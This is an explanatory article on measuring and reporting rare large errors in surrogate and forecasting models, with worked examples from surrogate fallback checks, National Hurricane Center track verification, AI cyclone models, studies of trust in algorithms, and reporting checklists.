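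The check that needs the least computation compares each input with the lowest and highest values in the training data. It catches values outside that range but misses unfamiliar combinations of values within it. If the training data includes very hot days and very windy days but no day that is both, a very hot, very windy day would still pass. A stricter check would draw the tightest convex boundary around all the training points and flag any input outside it. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes too much computation when there are many variables, and that most new cases would probably fall outside the boundary anyway.

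Range checks also raise some false alarms. With 39 independent inputs and 8,192 random training examples, about 1% of new cases from the same source would have at least one input outside its training range.

Another check is to train several copies of a surrogate from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* uses five copies of each design. For the fully connected designs, sending the 20% of predictions with the most disagreement to the solver would catch more than 80% of the errors above the 99th percentile, compared with 20% if the predictions were chosen at random.

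This check fails when the copies agree on a wrong answer. For one of the designs that compress the chemical state, the five copies typically differed by 0.008 orders of magnitude on the cloud data, while their average prediction was wrong by 1.91 orders of magnitude. The tests also used inputs from the same source as the training data. The team expects the copies to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, where a safeguard matters most, but says this needs further study.

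Falling back on the solver also limits the speedup. If the solver handles 20% of the calls, the chemistry can run at most five times faster, however fast the surrogate is. If the surrogate is 100 times faster than the solver and five copies of it run on every call, the chemistry runs four times faster.

A third approach predicts the size of the error directly. Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, estimate a high percentile of the likely error for each new input:

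1. Find the nearest inputs for which both the surrogate's and the simulator's outputs are known, and average the surrogate's errors there.
2. Add a correction for how far the new input is from those neighbours and how sparse the data are around it. A separate model learns a high percentile of this extra error.
3. Check whether the new input's position relative to the known data resembles the cases from which that model learned. If it does not, treat the estimate with caution.

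For example, if the errors at three neighbours are 2, 3 and 4°C and the correction is 5°C, the estimate is 8°C. With a tolerance of 6°C, the program would run the simulator.

The correction model needs examples of errors on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues divide the data into regions and, for each region, train a temporary surrogate on the others and measure its errors in the one left out. They discard the temporary surrogates afterwards, so the surrogate in use does not change. The method assumes that new cases will be judged against the same simulator used to measure the known errors.

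### Measuring the errors that remain after fallback

To test a surrogate with fallback, the evaluator runs both the surrogate and the simulator on the same new cases. The threshold for fallback has to come from other data, because a threshold tuned on the test cases will look better than it is. For cases that trigger fallback, the evaluator replaces the surrogate's output with the simulator's, so their error relative to the simulator is zero. The evaluator then computes the usual error measures over all the cases.

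Suppose a surrogate makes 100,000 predictions. Its error is 0.1°C in 99,000 of them and averages 20°C in the other 1,000. A fallback rule sends 20,000 of the predictions to the simulator, including 800 of the 1,000 with large errors. The mean error of the remaining 80,000 predictions depends on the size of the 200 large errors that the rule misses.

| Measure over all 100,000 cases | No fallback | Missed errors average 20°C | Missed errors average 60°C |
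|---|---|---|---|
| Share of large errors | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Mean error | 0.30°C | 0.12°C | 0.20°C |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 20°C | 4.1°C | 12.1°C |

The check catches 80% of the large errors in both fallback columns, but the expected shortfall is three times as high when it misses the worst ones. The share of failures caught is therefore not enough to judge a safeguard.

The evaluator should also report the error rate among the 80,000 predictions that the surrogate still makes, which is 0.25% here. Otherwise a developer could improve the overall figures just by sending more cases to the simulator. The same table should include the fallback rate and the running time.

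When a run makes many calls, its chance of failing depends on the rate of failures that the fallback doesn't catch. If one call in 10,000 fails independently and the fallback catches 80% of failures, a run of 10,000 calls has an 18% chance of at least one uncaught failure, compared with 63% without the fallback. Reducing that chance to 1% would require catching 99% of failures.

Testing calls separately is not enough when the surrogate's outputs become inputs to later calls, because each fallback to the simulator changes the states that follow. The evaluator has to run the whole system with fallback switched on and compare its final results with those of the simulator alone. If full simulator runs take too much computation, the evaluator can compare shorter runs and check a random sample of the accepted calls in longer ones. About 30,000 independent checks without a failure are needed to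 show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 accepted calls fails.

Some of these tests should use a region of inputs that the developer left out of training, such as the strongest radiation or the fastest flows. The developer can then measure the errors there and the share of them that the fallback check detects. If the surrogate fails in that region and the check does not detect it, the program should send all such inputs to the simulator until the developer has retrained and retested the surrogate.

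## Hurricane forecasts and public trust after large errors

The US National Hurricane Center compares forecasting models by their mean error but uses a percentile to draw its public forecast map. Its records show how much a single storm can change a model's results and reputation.

### The Center's mean errors

Each year the Center publishes the mean distance between its forecast and actual storm positions, in nautical miles (one is 1.15 miles or 1.85 km). The mean also has a government performance target. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 goal of 52 nautical miles for Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead. The Center missed it, with a mean of 53.4 over 148 forecasts. It would have met the goal if one forecast had been off by 50 nautical miles instead of 260.

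Storms are harder to forecast in some seasons than in others, so the Center also reports *skill*, the percentage by which its error is below that of a simple baseline model. The baseline, CLIPER5, uses only the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's recent motion. For five-day forecasts in 2025, the baseline's mean error was 438.5 nautical miles and the Center's was 162, a skill of 63%. Skill only partly adjusts for difficulty. From 1990 to 2009, the baseline's error explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in the Center's mean error at 24 hours, but only 23% at five days.

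The National Hurricane Center's mean track error for 2021–2025 was above the median at every lead time. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to a small number of cases with much larger errors, such as those for Philippe in 2023. The 2023 season accounted for 32% of the five-day forecasts in the sample and 44% of the total error, according to the yearly figures in the Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* combined with those for 2025. Without that season, the five-day mean would fall from 181 to 149 nautical miles.

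### How the Center sizes its forecast cone

The National Hurricane Center builds its cone from circles, one for each lead time, that hold two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years. Its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* gives the 2026 radii. Each mean below is an average of the published yearly means, weighted by the number of forecasts in each year.

| Hours ahead | Mean error, 2021–2025 (nautical miles) | Atlantic cone radius, 2026 (nautical miles) | Radius ÷ mean |
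|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 34 | 39 | 1.16 |
| 72 | 86 | 95 | 1.10 |
| 120 | 181 | 200 | 1.10 |

The radius is a little larger than the mean here, but the ratio of the radius to the mean depends on the error distribution. The ratio would be 1.18 if the north–south and east–west errors were independent and normal, with the same spread and no bias. It would be 1.10 for exponential errors and only 0.62 for lognormal errors with $\sigma = 1.5$, because large errors raise the mean without moving the percentile. If one of the 464 five-day forecasts had missed by 2,000 nautical miles instead of 500, the mean would have risen by about 3 nautical miles and the cone would have stayed the same.

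The public can therefore learn from the cone how often to expect a storm outside a circle, but not how far outside it might be. The cone's size also doesn't depend on how hard the current storm is to forecast. PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* explains this correctly, but says the cone's width is based on "average error", which has not been true for almost two decades.

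When the cone first appeared in 2002, its radii were the average errors of the previous ten years. Since 2007, the National Hurricane Center has used the 67th percentile of errors from the previous five years. If the radius is the mean error, the probability that the circle contains the storm depends on how the errors are distributed. The circle would hold 54% of positions under the normal assumption above and 63% if the errors were exponential. A radius set at a percentile gives the same probability for any distribution, as long as future errors resemble past ones.

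The National Hurricane Center shortened its averaging period from ten years to five because its forecasts had improved so much that ten-year averages no longer reflected their accuracy. More frequent Atlantic storms had also made five-year statistics more stable, according to an archived page from the Center. The yearly figures support the first reason, since the mean 72-hour error was 182 nautical miles for 1998–2007 but 154 for the last five of those years.

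In 2026 the National Hurricane Center began testing a cone made of ellipses instead of circles. The ellipses separate errors along the storm's path, which affect when it arrives, from errors to either side, which affect where it goes. The Center bases the ellipses on the 90th percentile of these errors and expects each one to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. Setting each axis separately at its own 90th percentile would not achieve that. If the two errors were independent and normal, the ellipse would contain the centre only 74% of the time, and its axes would have to be 30% longer to reach 90%.

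### Hurricane Melissa and the 2025 season

The Center first used AI models in its real-time operations during the 2025 season. One was a cyclone model from Google DeepMind, newer than GraphCast. Cangialosi and colleagues compare the DeepMind model's average forecast with the Center's official forecast and with several physics-based models, including the US Global Forecast System (GFS). All the forecasts cover the same Atlantic cases, which exclude the season's first two storms because the DeepMind model was not yet available.

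| Mean track error (nautical miles) | 24 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| ECMWF, physics-based | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| GFS | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 170 | 103 | 59 |

The season's most destructive storm was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports a preliminary average five-day GFS error of about 500 miles (434 nautical miles) for Melissa. GFS repeatedly forecast a turn out to sea that never happened. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) gives an average five-day error of only about 100 nautical miles for the official forecast. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*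 describes the DeepMind model's track forecasts for Melissa as comparable to the official ones or slightly better.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the season's averages without Melissa. The Center issued its first advisory on the storm on 21 October, and Melissa was still a hurricane when it reached Cuba on 29 October. With a forecast every six hours, at least 12 five-day forecasts could be checked against the storm's actual position. The table also shows the result if there were 20.

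| Five-day mean error (nautical miles) | All storms | Without Melissa, if 12 forecasts | Without Melissa, if 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 362 | about 345 | about 325 |
| Official forecast | 169 | about 185 | about 205 |
| GFS ÷ official | 2.2 | about 1.9 | about 1.6 |

Melissa accounts for part of the gap between GFS and the official forecast, mainly because the official forecast did unusually well on it. But GFS would have had a poor season even without Melissa. Leaving the storm out lowers GFS's five-day error by only about 5–10%, and the error remains far above the official forecast's. This estimate mixes preliminary and final figures, so only its broad pattern is reliable. The National Hurricane Center's public database, which lists the errors of individual official forecasts since 1970, allows an exact calculation for the official forecast but not for GFS.

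Leaving out Melissa would probably also raise the DeepMind model's mean five-day error, since the model did about as well as the official forecast on that storm. Its advantage was clearest at shorter lead times, where the sample was larger. At 72 hours its mean error was 18% below the official forecast's, but at five days the official forecast was slightly better.

In the eastern North Pacific, the DeepMind model's mean five-day error was 87 nautical miles, compared with 112 for the official forecast and 159 for GFS. The comparison includes only 49 five-day forecasts, but they cover different storms, so they support the DeepMind model more strongly than additional forecasts of Melissa would.

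Wallace Hogsett, then the Center's science and operations officer, was cautious about judging models by single storms. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), he singled out Melissa as a storm for which AI models gave valuable early guidance, but added that traditional models had done better in other cases and that judging a new model properly takes a long time.

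### Results from 2026

The DeepMind model did even better against the official forecast in 2026. Through 6 September, its mean track error across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific was up to 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days, according to preliminary figures in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In August, Google DeepMind announced that it was making the model open source and said the model's forecasts could give an extra day of warning (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026).

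A forecast with a low mean error can still be hard to use. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, the DeepMind model had a lower track error than any other model or the official forecast. But its forecasts jumped back and forth between runs, while the Center moved its track steadily east. The Center accepts slightly larger errors in return for steadier forecasts because officials have to plan evacuations around the forecasts. Mean error does not measure steadiness, which the Center reports separately as the amount forecasts change from one cycle to the next.

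In October, Hurricane Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) gives preliminary results from the company HurriLab. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the United States had track errors more than double the five-year average, and they predicted landfall at least a day too late. The DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead.

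Isaias was the only hurricane among the Atlantic's ten named storms in 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). An average season has 14 named storms and seven hurricanes. Public opinion of the models' Atlantic forecasts that year may therefore depend heavily on Isaias. The figures that combine both oceans are better evidence of general accuracy, although they too are preliminary.

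A model's reputation also depends on which error people care about. ECMWF's AI model forecast storm tracks well in 2025, but its wind forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. WPLG Local 10 reports that in August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction for the model's single forecast, which cut the wind error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. ECMWF had not yet corrected the model's ensemble, which forecasters use more.

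### ECMWF's count of large errors

The average error can fall while the worst forecasts get worse. In *Fraction of large forecast errors in global NWP*, Haiden, Ben Bouallegue and Janousek (2019) note that for some users the frequency of large errors matters at least as much as the average. ECMWF therefore added a headline score for the fraction of its forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground that have large errors.

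For each probability forecast, ECMWF calculates the continuous ranked probability score, the unweighted version of the threshold-weighted score described earlier. The score is zero for a perfect forecast and grows as the forecast distribution moves away from the observed temperature. ECMWF then reports the exceedance rate, the share of forecasts whose score is above a set threshold.

This measure can help answer two questions from Haiden and colleagues. They ask whether model upgrades that reduce the average error also reduce large errors. They also ask whether five-day forecasts now have the same error distribution as four-day forecasts did 10 to 15 years earlier, as well as the same average accuracy.

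For example, suppose an upgrade reduces the error from 2°C to 1.8°C in 990 of 1,000 forecasts but raises it from 6°C to 12°C in the other ten. The mean error falls by 7%. The share of errors above 5°C stays at 1%, while the share above 10°C rises from zero to 1%. A service that tracks only one threshold could miss the increase in large errors, so it should track several or also report expected shortfall.

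### Experiments on trust in algorithms

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people react to a model's errors. In five studies, participants saw forecasts from a statistical model, from a person, from both or from neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

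These experiments show that seeing a good model make errors can make people less willing to use it. Participants saw the model's ordinary errors along with any larger ones, so the results do not show that the largest errors cause most of this reluctance.

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) comes closer to testing the effect of error size. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, each additional unit of error mattered less to people as the error grew. They favoured methods that seemed likely to give a near-perfect answer and, other things being equal, methods whose performance varied more.

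This suggests that some people would prefer a model that is usually excellent and occasionally terrible. Suppose dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error in kilometers. In the buoy example from the first section, Model A misses by 1 km on 98 trips and by 100 km on two, so its average dissatisfaction is 1.18. Model B always misses by 2.5 km, so its average is 1.58. People with this preference would choose A, although its mean error is higher. The preference may not hold for forecasts that lives depend on, because large errors in these experiments did no physical harm.

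### False alarms and missed events

Research on weather warnings has higher stakes but usually counts wrong warnings instead of measuring the size of errors. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents of a tornado-prone region of the United States. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with records of warnings and tornadoes, and found that perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the errors people had experienced. The study relies on stated intentions and correlations, so it cannot show how much one missed tornado would change someone's behaviour.

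Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes tended to kill and injure more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. One explanation is that people who had experienced more false alarms were less likely to take shelter.

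Later surveys had different results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, collected 4,162 responses in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio was not correlated with the ratio residents perceived, and it did not predict whether they would take protective action. People who perceived more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to act. The two studies measure different things, since casualties depend on what people did in real tornadoes and survey results depend on what people report. The size of any false-alarm effect remains uncertain.

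False alarms are also a poor guide to the effect of rare errors because they are common. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

Experiments suggest that how forecasters present uncertainty can matter more than a small change in accuracy. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect how often participants followed the advice or how good their decisions were, but adding the probability of freezing improved both.

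In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested how people respond to forecasts that change repeatedly, as those for Lowell did. Participants used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close schools. Both inconsistent and inaccurate forecasts reduced trust, but inaccuracy reduced it more. A service that smooths its forecasts to keep public trust could therefore lose more trust than it gains if the smoothing makes them much less accurate.

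### Do large errors dominate trust in surrogate models?

These experiments and surveys show that visible errors can reduce trust, but not that a few large errors reduce it more than many small ones. The closest evidence, from Dietvorst and Bharti, suggests the opposite. None of the studies tested surrogate models or the engineers and scientists who use them. The evidence therefore does not establish that rare, large errors mostly determine how reliable people think surrogate models are.

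The evidence from the hurricane seasons is also inconclusive. Melissa and Isaias attracted much of the attention, but the models that forecast them well also had low errors across many other storms. Michael Lowry, WPLG Local 10's hurricane specialist, recalls that forecasters noticed early in the 2025 season, months before Melissa, that the GFS was performing poorly. They gave it less weight because it was less accurate, which is a reasonable response to evidence rather than the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues describe.

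Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of surrogate users forecasts with the same mean error. One group would see errors of similar size, and the other would see mostly small errors and a few very large ones. The researchers would then measure how often each group relied on the surrogate when it could also run the original simulator. They would need to repeat the test with different consequences for a large error, because an engineer may keep using a surrogate after an error that wastes an afternoon but not after one that damages a turbine.

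## Writing and checking an accuracy statement

Someone deciding whether to use a model needs a short account of its errors, written for that decision. It can fit in a paragraph, but it needs several error measures because no single one covers both ordinary and rare errors.

### What to include

1. The intended use and the tolerance. An error of 8 cm may be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.
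2. The number of independent cases. This limits how rare a failure the test can detect. Twenty forecasts of one flood count for much less than 20 floods.
3. The median and mean error together. The median describes an ordinary forecast, and the mean gives the total error over many forecasts.
4. P95 or P99. Readers with a different tolerance can still use a percentile.
5. The exceedance rate with confidence limits. The upper limit shows how high the true rate could plausibly be. If only one direction is dangerous, errors in that direction need their own count.
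6. Expected shortfall, if harm grows with the size of the error. The exceedance rate counts a narrow miss and a disaster equally.
7. Results by condition. Some users will face hard conditions more often than the test did.
8. Missing and excluded forecasts. Suppose a model exceeds the tolerance in 7 of 2,000 forecasts and produces nothing in 6 further cases. Its exceedance rate is 0.35% without the missing cases and 0.65% if they count as failures.
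9. A simple baseline, such as a forecast of no change. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that when a quantity changes purely at random, no model can truly beat this forecast, so any apparent improvement is luck.
10. A description of the worst cases. Users need to know whether they could have seen the failure coming.

### Two models of a river level

Suppose two surrogates stand in for a slow river simulator and predict the next day's water level at a ferry landing. The operator sets the height of the loading ramp from the prediction, and an error above 10 cm in either direction can injure someone. The operator accepts such errors on at most 1% of days. Model A's errors are lognormal with a median of 1 cm and $\sigma = 1.5$, and Model B's are lognormal with a median of 2 cm and $\sigma = 0.6$. The lognormal formulas given earlier lead to these figures:

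| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1 cm | 2 cm |
| Mean error | 3.1 cm | 2.4 cm |
| P95 | 12 cm | 5.4 cm |
| P99 | 33 cm | 8.1 cm |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 63 cm | 10 cm |
| Errors above 10 cm | 6.2% | 0.4% |

An evaluator then tests both models on the same 2,000 simulated days, and the results match the table. The details of weather, baseline and worst cases below are also invented. The statement for Model A might read:

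> Model A is not accurate enough for setting the ferry ramp, where errors above 10 cm are unsafe. We tested it on 2,000 simulated days, drawn independently and kept out of training. The median error was 1 cm and the mean was 3.1 cm (95% interval 2.7 to 3.5). The 99th percentile was 33 cm, and the worst 1% of errors averaged 63 cm. The error was above 10 cm on 124 days, or 6.2% (5.2% to 7.3%). These were 90 of the 200 days with more than 20 mm of rain and 34 of the other 1,800. The model gave a prediction for every day, and we excluded none. Using the previous day's level instead gives a median error of 6 cm, a mean of 11 cm and errors above 10 cm on 32% of days. The largest error, 160 cm, came when a levee failed upstream, which never happened in the training data.

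The statement for Model B might read:

> We tested Model B for the same use, on the same 2,000 days and against the same baseline. The median error was 2 cm and the mean was 2.4 cm (95% interval 2.3 to 2.5). P99 was 8.1 cm, and the worst 1% of errors averaged 10 cm. The error was above 10 cm on 7 days, or 0.4% (0.1% to 0.7%). Six of these were among the 200 days with more than 20 mm of rain. The model gave a prediction for every day, and we excluded none. The largest error was 15 cm, on the day of the levee failure. Model B is accurate enough for this use when the forecast is for 20 mm of rain or less. On wetter days the operator should run the simulator.

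The ferry operator should choose Model B, but only for drier days. Its overall exceedance rate meets the 1% limit, but on wet days the rate was 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 6.4%. The overall rate does not show this because only a tenth of the days were wet.

Model A is better for some other uses. Suppose a hydropower plant loses $10 for each centimetre of error, but an automatic gauge takes over when the error reaches 10 cm, so no error costs more than $100. The average daily loss is then about $22 with Model A and $24 with Model B. Without the gauge, the average loss would be $31 with A and $24 with B, so B would be the better choice. Model A also suits a user who needs predictions within 2 cm, since it misses that target on 32% of days, compared with 50% for B.

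### Questioning a report that gives one figure

A reader who knows only the mean error can calculate the total error and an upper limit on the exceedance rate. Each error above 10 cm adds at least 10 cm to the total, so with a mean of 3.1 cm, at most 31% of errors can be that large. Model A's true rate is a fifth of this limit. The reader should ask for the exceedance rate at their own tolerance, and for the median if they want to know the size of a typical error.

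A median alone gives even less information about large errors. For any tolerance above the median, the share of errors that exceed it could be anything from zero to 50%. It is most useful to request a list of all the errors, or at least the mean and the ten largest errors.

A ranking doesn't show how accurate the models are or how far apart they are. If the errors of Models A and B were independent, A would rank first on two-thirds of days. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that ranking can favour a method that is slightly better than its rivals on every series except one, where it is drastically worse. A model can also keep its rank while becoming much less accurate. In the rollout tests by Park and colleagues, the model with the lowest error over the short interval also had the lowest error over the full rollout in 18 of 24 comparisons. One of these models, Walrus, had an error of 0.11 over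 the short interval and 0.74 over the full rollout on a fluid–structure problem. Readers of a ranking therefore also need the models' errors and those of a simple baseline.

A model with a high correlation or $R^2$ can also make rare, very large errors. Lacasa and colleagues tested a surrogate model that predicts how close parts of an aircraft fuselage are to failing. On about a million test cases, $R^2$ was 0.999 for one type of failure, but a plot of the errors showed that very large ones, though rare, were far more common than a fitted normal or Laplace distribution would predict. In some of these cases, the model dangerously underestimated the risk of failure.

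### What the mean and median show together

Knowing both the mean and the median tightens the limit on the exceedance rate a little. Let $p$ be the share of errors above a tolerance $t$, and let $m$ be the median, with $t$ larger than $m$. At least half of the errors are $m$ or more, so the mean is at least $pt + (\tfrac{1}{2} - p)m$. Rearranging gives

$$p \le \frac{\text{mean} - m/2}{t - m}$$

For a tolerance of 10 cm, the limit falls from 31% to 29% for Model A and from 24% to 18% for Model B.

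The two figures cannot show whether the mean is high because of many moderate errors or a few enormous ones. All of these error distributions have a median of 1 cm and a mean of about 3.1 cm:

| Errors | Above 10 cm | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% are 1 cm, 40% are 6.25 cm | 0% | 6.25 cm |
| 99% are 1 cm, 1% are 211 cm | 1% | 211 cm |
| Pareto, α = 1.23 | 3% | about 130 cm |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 (Model A) | 6.2% | 63 cm |
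| 80% are 1 cm, 20% are 11.5 cm | 20% | 11.5 cm |

A reader who assumes that the errors are lognormal can calculate $\sigma$ from the ratio of the mean to the median, and then calculate every other measure. If the errors are Pareto instead, this method gives twice the true exceedance rate and half the true expected shortfall. A mean close to the median does not prove that the forecasts are safe either, as in the earlier example of Pareto errors with $\alpha = 3$.

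### Measures chosen late and percentiles from small samples

Model A's developer could truthfully advertise a median error 50% lower than B's, and B's developer could truthfully advertise a mean error 22% lower than A's. If either developer chose the measure after seeing the results, the comparison does little to help readers decide which model suits them. Choosing a tolerance after seeing the results creates the same problem. Model A's error exceeds 3 cm slightly less often than B's (23% of days against 25%), but it exceeds 4 cm more often (18% against 12%).

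Readers should ask when the evaluator chose the measure and the tolerance, and check whether a test plan or an earlier version of the report used different ones. Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to change, such as finding that zero outcomes make percentage errors meaningless. They should then give the results on both the original and new measures, and explain the change.

A percentile can also come from too few cases. Software will calculate a P99 from 50 errors, usually by interpolating between the two largest. But there is a 61% chance that all 50 errors are below the true P99, in which case the calculated value is too low. To check a percentile quickly, a reader can multiply the number of independent cases by the share of errors beyond it. The result must be about 3 or more to give a 95% upper confidence limit for the percentile. For P99 with 50 cases, the result is 0.5. For P99.9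 with the 2,000 ferry days, it is 2, so the evaluator was right to stop at P99.

Even a large test set can mislead if its cases closely resemble the training data. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, criticises surrogate studies that run a simulator at closely spaced settings and then split the runs at random, so that nearly every test case has a close neighbour in training. The errors of his group's own surrogates were routinely several times larger on settings beyond the training range. Lacasa and colleagues check for this resemblance by measuring the distance from each test case to the nearest training case. They flag a test case as too close if this distance is smaller than 97.5% of the nearest-neighbour distances within the training data.

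### Published reporting guidelines

The EPIFORGE checklist for epidemic forecasts has 19 items. A panel of 46 people helped to choose them by scoring each proposed item for importance (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*). Roohi proposes a checklist for surrogate models of gas flow, and Baygin and colleagues offer one for machine learning in general. The table compares each checklist's reporting items for numerical predictions.

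| Part of the statement | Pollett and colleagues | Roohi | Baygin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and tolerance | Purpose, but no tolerance | Range of inputs, but no tolerance | No |
| Number of cases | Validation data and period | Number of simulator runs | Number of cases |
| Mean and median | Any measure, with a justification | No | Mean error and RMSE, with a plot |
| P95 or P99, exceedance rate, expected shortfall | No | No | No |
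| Confidence limits on the accuracy figures | No | No | 95% interval and its method |
| Results by condition | Forecast horizon | Inside and beyond the training range | No |
| Missing or excluded forecasts | Treatment of input data only | No | Treatment of zero outcomes only |
| Baseline | Where possible | Strongest inexpensive method | Reference for $R^2$ only |
| Worst cases | General weaknesses | No | No |

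None of the three requires a measure of the largest errors. An author could follow any of them in full and still leave the ferry operator unaware that Model A fails on 6.2% of days. EPIFORGE's omission is partly deliberate, because Pollett and colleagues set out to standardise what researchers report without telling them how to forecast.

Reporting the mean error and RMSE together, as Baygin and colleagues recommend, gives some warning. The RMSE is 9.5 cm for Model A, three times its mean error, and 2.9 cm for Model B, only 1.2 times its mean error. Applying a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality to both figures also shows that no more than about 4% of Model B's errors exceed 10 cm, whatever their distribution. For Model A, the inequality gives no tighter limit than the mean alone.

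The guidelines also include useful items missing from the ten above. Pollett and colleagues ask whether researchers made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, and they recommend publishing forecasts with a time stamp, which lets readers confirm this. For surrogates, Roohi asks for the amount of random noise in the simulator's own output, so that readers can compare the surrogate's errors with it.

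Roohi also wants authors to state how many times someone must use a surrogate before it saves computing time. Suppose the training data took 400 simulator runs of 10 hours each, training took another 50 hours, and each prediction takes almost no time. The surrogate then saves time only after about 405 predictions.

Weather agencies have tried to standardise the measures. A standard on a Met Office website for verifying long-range forecasts specifies a skill score based on squared error for single-number forecasts, with the long-term average as the baseline and separate results for each season. But in 2012, a WMO meeting on forecast verification listed the choice of scores, baselines and confidence intervals among the matters that needed agreement.

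Current practice for surrogates is less consistent. Semenova (2025), in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, reviewed 20 recent studies and found that most relied on measures such as the RMSE and few quantified uncertainty. In one of the 20, on surrogates for complex physical systems, the researchers accepted a model only if both its average and its maximum error were below set tolerances. That rule is simple and covers large errors, but the maximum depends on how many cases the researchers test.

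Authors who must follow one of these checklists can still add the missing measures. EPIFORGE, for example, has an item for describing and justifying the measure of accuracy, and authors could report the tolerance, exceedance rate and expected shortfall there.
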